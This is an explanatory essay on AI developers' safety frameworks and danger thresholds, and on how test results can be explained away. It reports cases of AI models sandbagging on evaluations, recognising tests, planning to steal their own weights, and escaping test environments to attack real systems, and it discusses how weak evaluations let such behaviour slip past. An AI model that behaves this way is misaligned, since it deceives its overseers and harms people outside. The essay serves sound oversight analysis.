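# How AI Developers Can Explain Away Their Own Danger Thresholds

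## What a tripwire is and what it is meant to trigger

In AI safety, a tripwire is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that should trigger a restriction on an AI system. The sign might be a certain score on a test of hacking skill, or beginners completing difficult laboratory work with a model's coaching. The restriction might be tighter security, a delayed release or a complete stop. Since 2023 the leading AI developers, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published such signs for their own models, along with the steps they will take if one appears. The same companies run most of the tests and decide whether the results count as a sign. A developer can therefore explain a warning away, which means avoiding the promised response with an argument it would not have accepted before the warning came.

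### From automatic shutdown to a written promise

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described tripwires in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people and how to control them. He used the term for "mechanisms to automatically detect and react to various kinds of containment failure" or attempts to break the rules. Bostrom divided methods of control into those that shape what an AI wants and those that limit what it can do. Tripwires belong to the second group, along with boxing (cutting the AI off from the outside world), incentives (arranging its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating) and stunting (limiting its hardware, memory or data).

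John Danaher's 2014 summary of the chapter for the IEET, a technology ethics institute, lists three kinds of tripwire. A behavioural tripwire is a ring of detectors around a boxed AI that would catch, for example, an attempt at radio contact. A content tripwire monitors the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as a shift in how it represents its final goals. An ability tripwire is a regular test of what the AI can do, and it goes off if the AI gains a new ability, improves unusually fast or nears a capability threshold. If the AI crosses any of these tripwires, the developers shut the project down and destroy it. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* adds that the testers would hide the tests from the system and might set "honey pots", temptations meant to make a dangerous AI reveal itself.

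The ability tripwire is the closest to what developers use today, but Bostrom's version reacts automatically and guards against the AI. Bostrom separately described how the interests of an AI project's sponsors may differ from those of the engineers they hire, a problem that, on Danaher's reading, he considered nothing very unusual. Still, one weakness Danaher reports is that developers may grow impatient with tripwires that keep halting their work, and undermine them.

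The version that companies adopted has no automatic part. In 2023 ARC Evals, an organisation now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that each developer write a "responsible scaling policy" stating how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. The policy would set limits, meaning the specific observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe, or quite possibly unsafe. It would also list the protections needed to contain catastrophic risks and describe an evaluation procedure that would catch early signs of the limits promptly. If a model passed the limits and the developer could not improve its protections quickly, the developer would pause further gains in capability until it could. For accountability, the proposal also covered how outsiders could check that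 the developer was keeping its word, and how to prevent rushed or opaque changes to the policy.

Much of the appeal was that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is could sign the same document. Someone who thinks the danger is remote expects no model to reach the limits for a long time, so agreeing to them requires little beyond testing. Anthropic published the first policy of this type in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve developers that had one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

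### A worked example: advice on building weapons

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, described them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y", made before any model can do X. In the example Karnofsky works through at length, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

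The "then" requires the developer to deploy such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. This is hard to ensure, because users can often "jailbreak" a model, using patterns of dialogue that get it to break its rules. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can strip out the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky notes that in practice this probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

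To test whether a model is near a tripwire, researchers would ideally give determined people with no relevant expertise some basic equipment and the model, tell them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers could instead set tasks that imitate the hardest steps with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between people, but these trials are slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future AI over a chat channel, and build quicker tests from the transcripts. Most testing in 2024 was simpler than any of these, with developers giving the model questions in biology or chemistry.

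These simple tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a failure is more informative than a pass. A model that does badly on the questions is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may only be good at answering questions. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, where the developer introduces protections when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is fairly close, instead of waiting until the model clearly has it.

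### The steps in a present-day framework

A safety framework is a published document that sets out a developer's thresholds, tests and responses. The three discussed most often are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three began as voluntary, but California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

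| Developer | Version in force | Names for its levels | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 (July 2026) | Capability or usage thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025) | High, Critical | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | An internal governance body |

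OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is rewriting its framework.

Each framework starts from capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said stronger protections are needed. For weapons, Anthropic's lower threshold is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. OpenAI's High threshold is a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's is a model that gives actors with low to medium resources extra help that adds expected harm "at severe scale",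 compared with a world without generative AI.

Because the baselines are fixed, a developer that compares its model with the tools of 2021 cannot score it as harmless on the grounds that a rival has since released a model that helps just as much. The words for degree are less precise, since none of the three developers attaches a number to "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe" in these definitions.

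Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research is more quantitative. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles and Anthropic can plausibly attribute the doubling largely to automation. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain.

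Developers also set levels above and below the main ones. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model, one that could open up a new kind of route to severe harm, while it is still in development. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. It also uses an alert threshold, which *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes as marginally below each critical level. A model that reaches the alert threshold may cross the critical level in the foreseeable future, perhaps before the next scheduled assessment. This early warning threshold is the same idea as Karnofsky's buffer, and is meant to give the developer time to prepare.

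The developer then runs capability evaluations, which test whether the model has the dangerous ability. Outsiders may test the model too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) goes through its model level by level and has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. But the developer weighs the outside results as evidence alongside its own.

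The present system differs most from Bostrom's automatic one in that people decide what the results mean. At Anthropic, staff experts assess the risk and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. The officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means. Anthropic has defined the danger in advance, but says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

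OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, assesses whether a model has met a danger threshold. It also approves the accounts of how harm might occur that the thresholds are based on. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a finding OpenAI made itself. Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new version overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

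When a developer concludes that its model has crossed the threshold, it must apply the security and deployment safeguards that its framework requires from then on. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises at least its ASL-3 safeguards, which include automatic filters on dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find jailbreaks, and a set of security controls. Google DeepMind recommends a security level meant to stop insiders and attackers who are not backed by a state.

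What Anthropic commits to do when a threshold is crossed now depends partly on other companies. Its current policy separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. *Superintelligence 13* raised much the same worry about Bostrom's controls, that a restrained AI might just be overtaken by an unrestrained one from someone less careful. Anthropic does promise to delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past the AI-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

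The last step is deciding whether to release the model or hold it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, overseen by a board committee. At Google DeepMind, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a written safety case before broad deployment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing directors.

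Anthropic makes one exception, for arguments based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already allow. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must approve the risk report themselves. The company also decides when to hold back. It did so on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

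### What outsiders get to see

The public learns about these decisions mostly from two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model's release and describes the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards in place. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the catastrophic risk from a developer's models. Anthropic issues one every three to six months. It includes models that it uses only internally if they could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

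The reports consist more of long arguments than of tables of scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment.

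Anthropic guarantees review by outside human reviewers only in some cases. It commits to a full external review when a report covers a model past the AI-research threshold and also leaves out information that readers need to judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is past that threshold. The trust can ask for a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the policy gives them no veto. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it judged the risk correctly.

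## The assumption that developers will act on a warning

Publishing a threshold makes nobody safer unless the developer acts when a model reaches it. Several things have to go right for that to happen, and the argument for relying on tripwires takes all of them for granted. It has five premises:

1. If a model becomes dangerous, an observable sign of the danger appears early enough for the developer to respond.
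2. The developer reads the sign as showing that the model has crossed the threshold.
3. The threshold it applies is the one it set beforehand.
4. It gives the response it promised.
5. It keeps that response up for long enough to matter.

If each premise had a 90% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

Premise 1, that a sign appears in time, depends mostly on the science of testing. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. The model may have an ability that the testers failed to draw out, or it may deliberately do badly. On the other hand, the forum post *Preparing for a warning shot* finds less reason than before to assume, as early writers on AI safety often did, that things would go from seeming fine to being lost with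 hardly any warning. One reason it gives is that models' abilities have turned out to be so uneven.

Premise 5, that the response lasts, depends on the developer's finances and its competitors. Anthropic's policy once included a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Collman and colleagues found that the company had removed this promise by March 2025, and that no other developer's framework had ever contained one.

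The discussion below covers premises 2 to 4. These concern the stage after a warning sign has appeared, when people inside the company are deciding what it means and whether they still have to do what they said they would.

### What counts as explaining away

Explaining away a warning signal requires an argument that the developer came up with only after the signal arrived and would have rejected before. This differs from missing the signal, openly breaking the promise to act on it, or correctly dismissing a false alarm.

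OceanGate, a company that took tourists down to the wreck of the Titanic, missed a warning sign. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky tell the story in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When critics said that the submersible's carbon-fibre hull would fail, OceanGate replied that it had sensors measuring the strain. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, the sensors recorded a permanent change. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives without trouble, but in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. On this account, OceanGate had no theory of which measurements meant danger, so it had no danger threshold to explain away.

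A broken promise is easier to spot when the developer admits that its model has crossed a danger threshold and releases it anyway. Customers, staff and governments can then respond as they see fit. If the developer explains the result away, it appears to have kept its promise, and outsiders may never learn that there was anything to object to.

Some warnings are false alarms, and developers are right to dismiss them. A model might score highly on a biology test because the answers were in its training data, and then do badly on fresh questions. In *The Lemoine Effect*, Soares and Yudkowsky discuss Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Their best guess is that Lemoine was wrong about that model, but they worry about a pattern in which the most easily alarmed person raises an alarm too early, everyone else correctly dismisses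 it, and nobody can easily raise it again once the technology has improved.

One way to tell an excuse from a correct dismissal is to ask whether the developer would have accepted the same argument before it saw the result, or if the result had been the opposite. Suppose a model does well in a simulated laboratory exercise and the developer objects that the exercise is too artificial to prove anything. If the developer would have reported a low score in its system card as evidence of safety, the objection is an excuse.

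Treating high and low scores differently is sometimes justified. Karnofsky's primer explained why a low score on an easy test is more informative than a high one. A developer can reasonably write down in advance that a low score settles the matter and a high score means running a harder test. If the score is high, the developer is then obliged to run the harder test.

In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Soares and Yudkowsky write that when companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights, they "found reasons to dismiss each incident". One sample reason they give is that "the AI was too incompetent to actually succeed". That is a relevant answer if the developer had said it would worry about a model *able* to escape, but an excuse if it had said that any attempt would count. The other is that the behaviour appeared only because the test was contrived, which is an excuse if the developer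 would have taken good behaviour in the same test as a good sign. Soares and Yudkowsky attribute neither remark to a particular company, so the passage describes a pattern but offers little evidence for it.

The symmetry test is weak because it depends on what someone would have said in a situation that never arose. Outsiders can judge that only if the developer wrote down its reasoning before the result came in. The developer's own staff may not do much better, because an argument they think of under pressure can feel like something they believed all along.

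### Three warnings and three excuses

Excuses do the most damage when a developer considers its warnings one at a time. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, or odds of 1 to 9. The developer runs three independent tests, and all three come back positive. Each positive result is three times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it has not. By Bayes' rule, each result triples the odds, so the three together raise them to 27 to 9, a 75% chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

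Now suppose someone finds a separate reason to doubt each test's result. Perhaps one test used leaked questions, another had a lenient grader, and the third gave the model unrealistic help. Each reason cuts the ratio for its test from 3 to 1.2, so the result is now barely more likely if the model has crossed the threshold than if it hasn't.

| Tests explained away | Combined ratio | Chance of a crossing |
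|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 75% |
| One | 10.8 | 55% |
| Two | 4.3 | 32% |
| All three | 1.7 | 16% |

Each of the three reasons might persuade a fair-minded reader who looked at that test alone. But if each has a 50% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all three are right is only one in eight. A developer that discusses each test in a separate meeting never has to consider that combined chance. Even at 16%, the developer should be more worried than it was before it ran the tests.

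The developer could fairly reply that the tests may not be independent. Three sets of written biology questions may all reward the same exam-taking skill, in which case the second and third positive results add little. If they add nothing, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is 25%, the same as after one positive result.

Even a small risk of a shared flaw can make a large difference. Suppose a sound test comes back positive 90% of the time for a model past the threshold and 30% of the time for one below it, which gives the ratio of three. If there is also a 10% chance that all three tests share a defect that produces positive results whatever the model can do, the probability of three positives is about 76% for a model that has crossed the threshold and 12% for one that has not. The combined ratio drops from 27 to about 6, and the chance that the model has crossed drops from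 75% to 40%.

So a developer that doubts its tests may well be right, and an outsider who multiplies the ratios may be too alarmed. But the developer is making a single claim, that the tests share a flaw, and it can check this by running a test without the flaw. It also has to apply the same reasoning to low scores. If it would have presented three low scores as three separate reasons for confidence, it cannot count three high scores as only one reason for concern.

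### Why a sensible promise can look wrong when it falls due

Even a developer that reads the evidence correctly and made its promise sincerely can find, when the time comes, that keeping the promise looks like a mistake. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the standard account, showed that a government can get worse results by always choosing the best policy for the current situation than by following a rule, even if it knows exactly what its policies will do and its aims never change.

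One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, it is best to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government says it won't build any. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can work out that the government will want to protect any houses that exist, so they build there, and the government builds the dams and levees. Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented something, the public gains most if anyone can copy it, but inventors who expect to be copied have less reason to invent.

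In the two-period version of the argument, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how those decisions depend on policy, and S measures how well things turn out for society. People decide x₁ before the second policy arrives, but with an eye to what they expect it to be. For the best overall plan, π₂ has to satisfy

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0$$

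A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given, since people have already acted. It therefore leaves out the last term, the one with the brackets, which is the effect of the expected policy on what they did. Kydland and Prescott stress that the government is not being short-sighted, since it considers the whole future. It goes wrong because nothing makes it count an effect that lies in the past.

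If investors and customers expect an AI developer to find some way of releasing its next model, they commit money and plans to it, and stopping becomes much more expensive by the time a worrying result arrives. By then, the developer has already had most of the benefit of promising to stop, and breaking the promise will not undo it. Talented people may have joined because they believed the promise, and officials may have put off regulation.

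Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 looks at least partly like a case of this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, notes that the earlier policy included a commitment to pause development. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, says the new version abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic's reason was again competition. Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, argued for the change and now considers making specific commitments a mistaken strategy.

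Other people had expected Anthropic to keep its commitments. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and said outsiders should hold the company to it.

Developers sometimes change their minds for reasons other than time inconsistency. They learn a lot between making a promise and having to keep it, and new facts can be a good reason to change course. Anthropic had certainly learned more by 2026 about how its rivals behave, but competition itself was not a new fact, since people had worried about it since Bostrom's book.

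Holding a model back also means losing revenue and research time immediately, and much of that loss falls on the developer. The harm from releasing it is uncertain, would come later, and would fall mostly on other people. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model past a threshold leads to disaster one time in a hundred. A developer that explains its warnings away will seem to have been right 99 times out of 100, as NASA seemed to be right about its shuttle launches before it lost Challenger in 1986. Over fifty such releases, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%.

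### Reasons to expect excuses

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known argument for pessimism and is older than any safety framework. It starts from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reacted, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting.

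Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. People leave when they hear an alarm because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects advanced AI to give warning signs like the smoke but none like the alarm, because the smoke is "always going to be arguable". When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could have taken it as a sign that machines were nearing general intelligence, but it turned out mostly to show that chess was easier than they had thought. Someone can say the same about the next achievement, and will sometimes be right.

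The writer Gwern made a similar point about the alarming behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes Gwern's remark that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, a warning shot does no terrible harm, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug.

Written thresholds are in effect an attempt to build the alarm that Yudkowsky said would never exist. A developer decides and publishes what will count as a warning before anyone is under pressure. This helps only as far as the wording is exact, and a threshold that depends on the word "significantly" leaves plenty of room for argument. The developer's staff also usually see the results first, and until the company announces that a threshold has been crossed, outsiders have no common knowledge of it.

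In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Soares and Yudkowsky say that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence "even in their own minds", and that experts will therefore never agree on what any single observation means. They also expect most early warnings to be unimpressive, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not do a tenth of the damage that a superintelligence could. The bad behaviour shows up occasionally, in artificial conditions, in systems too weak to do much harm.

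Collman and colleagues describe the commercial side of the same incentive. They suspect that an honest estimate of the total risk would put off investors and lead policymakers to ask whether these companies should exist. They reviewed five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025, found that none provided for putting probabilities on the risks, and concluded that this was no coincidence. Readers can confirm the omission in the documents, but the motive is a guess, since a company that did not know how to calculate the probabilities would also have left them out.

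Soares had earlier looked for evidence in the response to COVID. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he recalls advising people in early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. If the world could not agree to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, right after a pandemic had killed millions and when only a few researchers supported the work, he saw little hope of agreement on AI, where far more money is at stake. He reports that campaigners achieved almost nothing. This is one case, and it concerns governments, not AI developers. Commenters replied with examples of governments acting on threats, such as by preparing for the Y2K computer bug and tracking asteroids. One suggested that a warning might lead AI companies to slow down without any change in policy.

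### Reasons to expect action

In a reply to Yudkowsky, Grace (2021) accepts that embarrassment makes groups too slow to react but denies that they need an alarm. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks that groups usually escape danger through accumulating evidence, growing discussion, and a few brave people who speak up early despite looking silly. Grace admits that this process is not obviously adequate for AI, but thinks it is far from paralysis.

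Grace also suggests that an alarm can give a cautious person something objective to point to when they later defend their decision. A published threshold could do this for an employee who wants to delay a launch. The employee can show that the model fits a description the company has already agreed to, rather than having to convince colleagues that it feels dangerous.

Developers also have self-interested reasons to keep their word. A company that released a model it had promised to hold back could lose the trust of customers and officials, and would probably face lawsuits if people were hurt. In California it would also be breaking the law. But these pressures discourage an open breach much more than they discourage explaining a result away. They may even encourage explaining it away, since a company that never admits its model crossed a threshold has no visible breach to answer for.

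Staff are better placed to object, because they see the results and may remember what everyone expected beforehand. A company that depends on a few skilled researchers has reason to listen to them, but does not always do so. OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told senior management in January 2018 that monitoring the hull was not enough and refused to authorise crewed tests without a scan for flaws. Soares and Yudkowsky report that OceanGate fired him. Resignations can also make things worse, because the most worried people tend to leave first and less worried colleagues then make the next decision.

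Leading developers themselves talk about scenarios as bad as human extinction. People who believe that could happen also have a strong personal reason to take a warning seriously, but it is less clear what they will do. Fear may lead them to stop, or to decide that leaving the work to a less careful rival would be worse, which is roughly the argument Anthropic gave for loosening its promise.

Events have already gone against the bleakest predictions. A commenter on Soares's 2022 post cited a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that, by 2028, some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model after the model escaped from its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). After a more serious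 escape that month, the company quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused some training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that the response came at "significant cost". OpenAI also admits there that one of its teams had seen early signals in late May, some of which should have led to action sooner. By the time OpenAI paused the training, its models had broken into another company's systems, which is much harder to explain away than a test score.

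## How ambiguous test results leave room for a harmless reading

A capability evaluation rarely shows plainly whether a model has crossed a threshold. Somebody has to interpret the result, and a harmless interpretation is usually available and sometimes correct.

### Where the doubt comes from

Testers have to use stand-ins for the real danger, so a developer whose model scores high can say that the model is good at the test tasks but not at the dangerous ones. That claim is justified if someone can name the missing skill and show that the model doesn't supply it. For example, a virology exam doesn't test whether beginners following the model's advice can get an experiment to work, but a laboratory trial with beginners does. Until someone runs that trial, a developer that dismisses the exam score is guessing.

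A model can also score high by remembering solutions from its training data. METR acknowledges that 64 of the tasks in HCAST, its collection of software tasks, have public solutions, or about 34%. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* concludes that those solutions are almost certainly in the training data of leading models, though it is unclear how many of the 64 tasks are among the 97 in METR's benchmark. A developer can check for memorization fairly easily by testing the model on new tasks of the same difficulty.

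A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, which is the harmless reading, or that the testers failed to draw it out. Models often do better with good scaffolding, the software that lets them use tools, check their work and try again. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 20% of attempts. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts, and can easily tell which ones worked, has an 89% chance of at least one success.

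METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised this problem about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had argued that the model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought that very expensive scaffolding, such as voting among 1,000 attempts, could plausibly get the model to do hour-long software tasks reliably. It still accepted that the model posed little risk of sabotage, because the scaffolding would be impractical and even a model that could do hour-long tasks would probably be far too weak to be dangerous. The second reason gets weaker with each generation of models, because a model just below a threshold might need only slightly better scaffolding to pass it.

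A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic thought this would rarely help a model with hidden goals, because people give an unreliable model less work and less access. METR disagreed, because such a model could benefit from misleading researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

Tests of how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do, are also hard to interpret because the model may recognise the test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with normal safeguards removed and internet access allowed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that in ten runs a model took action against real targets on the internet. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used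 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they could tell they were in a test.

The same doubt applies to the alignment scores that developers publish. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game these benchmarks. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

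The reassuring explanation is right if the good behaviour continues where a model can't distinguish a test from ordinary work. Records of real use are good evidence of whether it does. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, raised the worry that the model's recognition of tests had weakened Anthropic's assessment of it, and METR based some of its confidence on several weeks of public use without major incidents. But this evidence arrives only after release, so it can't help a developer decide whether to release the model.

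A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high on it that it no longer shows whether they are below a threshold. The harmless reading is that the test was too easy for a top score to mean anything. That may be right, but low scores on the same test were the developer's evidence that earlier models were safe, and it lacks that evidence for the new model. To replace it, the developer needs a harder test that the new model clearly fails.

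Finally, many tests are small, so luck affects the score. In the AI Security Institute's challenge, ten of 122 runs included a real-world attack. At that rate, a tester who stopped after ten runs would have had about a 43% chance of seeing none. METR's time horizons, which measure AI ability by how long a model's tasks would take a human, have a similar problem. One of the work's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. A developer can fairly describe many results as "within the margin of error", but that doesn't settle what the developer should do about them.

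### Eighteen tasks out of forty

Suppose a developer has said a model crosses a threshold if it can pass at least half of all tasks of a certain kind. The developer tests a new model on 40 of them, and the model passes 18, or 45%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate runs from about 30% to 60%, so the model may be well below the threshold or somewhat above it.

The same model with the same score can be treated differently depending on who has the burden of proof. Under a rule-in standard, the threshold counts as crossed only once someone has shown that the model crossed it. The bottom of the interval is below 50%, so nobody has shown this, and the developer does nothing. Under a rule-out standard, the threshold counts as crossed unless someone has shown that a crossing is unlikely. The top of the interval is above 50%, so nobody has shown this either, and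 the required safeguards apply.

| Tasks passed, out of 40 | Rule-in standard | Rule-out standard |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | No new safeguards | No new safeguards |
| 14 to 26 | No new safeguards | Safeguards apply |
| 27 or more | Safeguards apply | Safeguards apply |

The middle row covers a third of the possible scores, and a model near the threshold is likely to score in that range. A model with a true pass rate of 55%, which is past the threshold, would pass 27 or more tasks only about 8% of the time, so a rule-in standard would miss it about 92% of the time. A rule-out standard would make the opposite mistake just as often, imposing safeguards on a model with a true pass rate of 45%.

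Adding tasks narrows the interval slowly. With 160 tasks and the same 45% score, it still runs from about 38% to 53%. The developer would need about 385 tasks before a score of 45% ruled out a true rate of 50%. Even then, the interval would account only for chance in the choice of tasks and the model's performance on them, not for the possibility that the tasks are a poor substitute for the real danger or that a better scaffold would have raised the score.

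Which mistake is worse depends on the costs. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L is the loss from leaving a dangerous model unprotected, and C is the cost of protecting a harmless one, then safeguards are worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If the loss would be nine times the cost (C), the developer should act at a probability of 10%. Filters on questions about biological weapons inconvenience some scientists but might prevent a pandemic, so a rule-out standard seems clearly right for them. C is much larger for a promise to stop all development, so a developer could reasonably ask for more evidence first. Anthropic used a rule-out standard in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

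A developer that hasn't chosen a standard in advance can choose one after seeing the score. If the model passed 18 tasks out of 40, the developer could truthfully say either "we found no evidence that the model crossed the threshold" or "we could not rule out that it did". It can also adjust how sure it needs to be. If the model had passed 15 tasks, the top of the 95% interval would be about 53%, and a rule-out standard would require safeguards. With an 80% interval, the top would be about 48%, and the same standard would not require them. An 80% interval is fine if the developer picked it before the test.

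### A staff survey in place of a test

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 provides a real example of a test score on the unfavorable side of a threshold. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The worry is that AI that can do nearly all research work could advance technology fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or could cause harm by itself if it had dangerous goals. Anthropic's main argument was that the model could not fully automate research in important fields and was not very close to doing so. It focused on AI research because it understands that field best and expects it to be an early indicator for the others.

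Anthropic's tests no longer provided much support for this. On one internal set of machine-learning tasks, the model reached or nearly reached the top score on most of them. Another set used scaled-down versions of research projects like those Anthropic's staff had worked on. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out a model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher, a figure based on the test designer's judgement. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. On a public benchmark, the model solved an average of about 21 of the 45 hardest software problems, which left room for improvement. Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to show with concrete evaluations that its models fell short.

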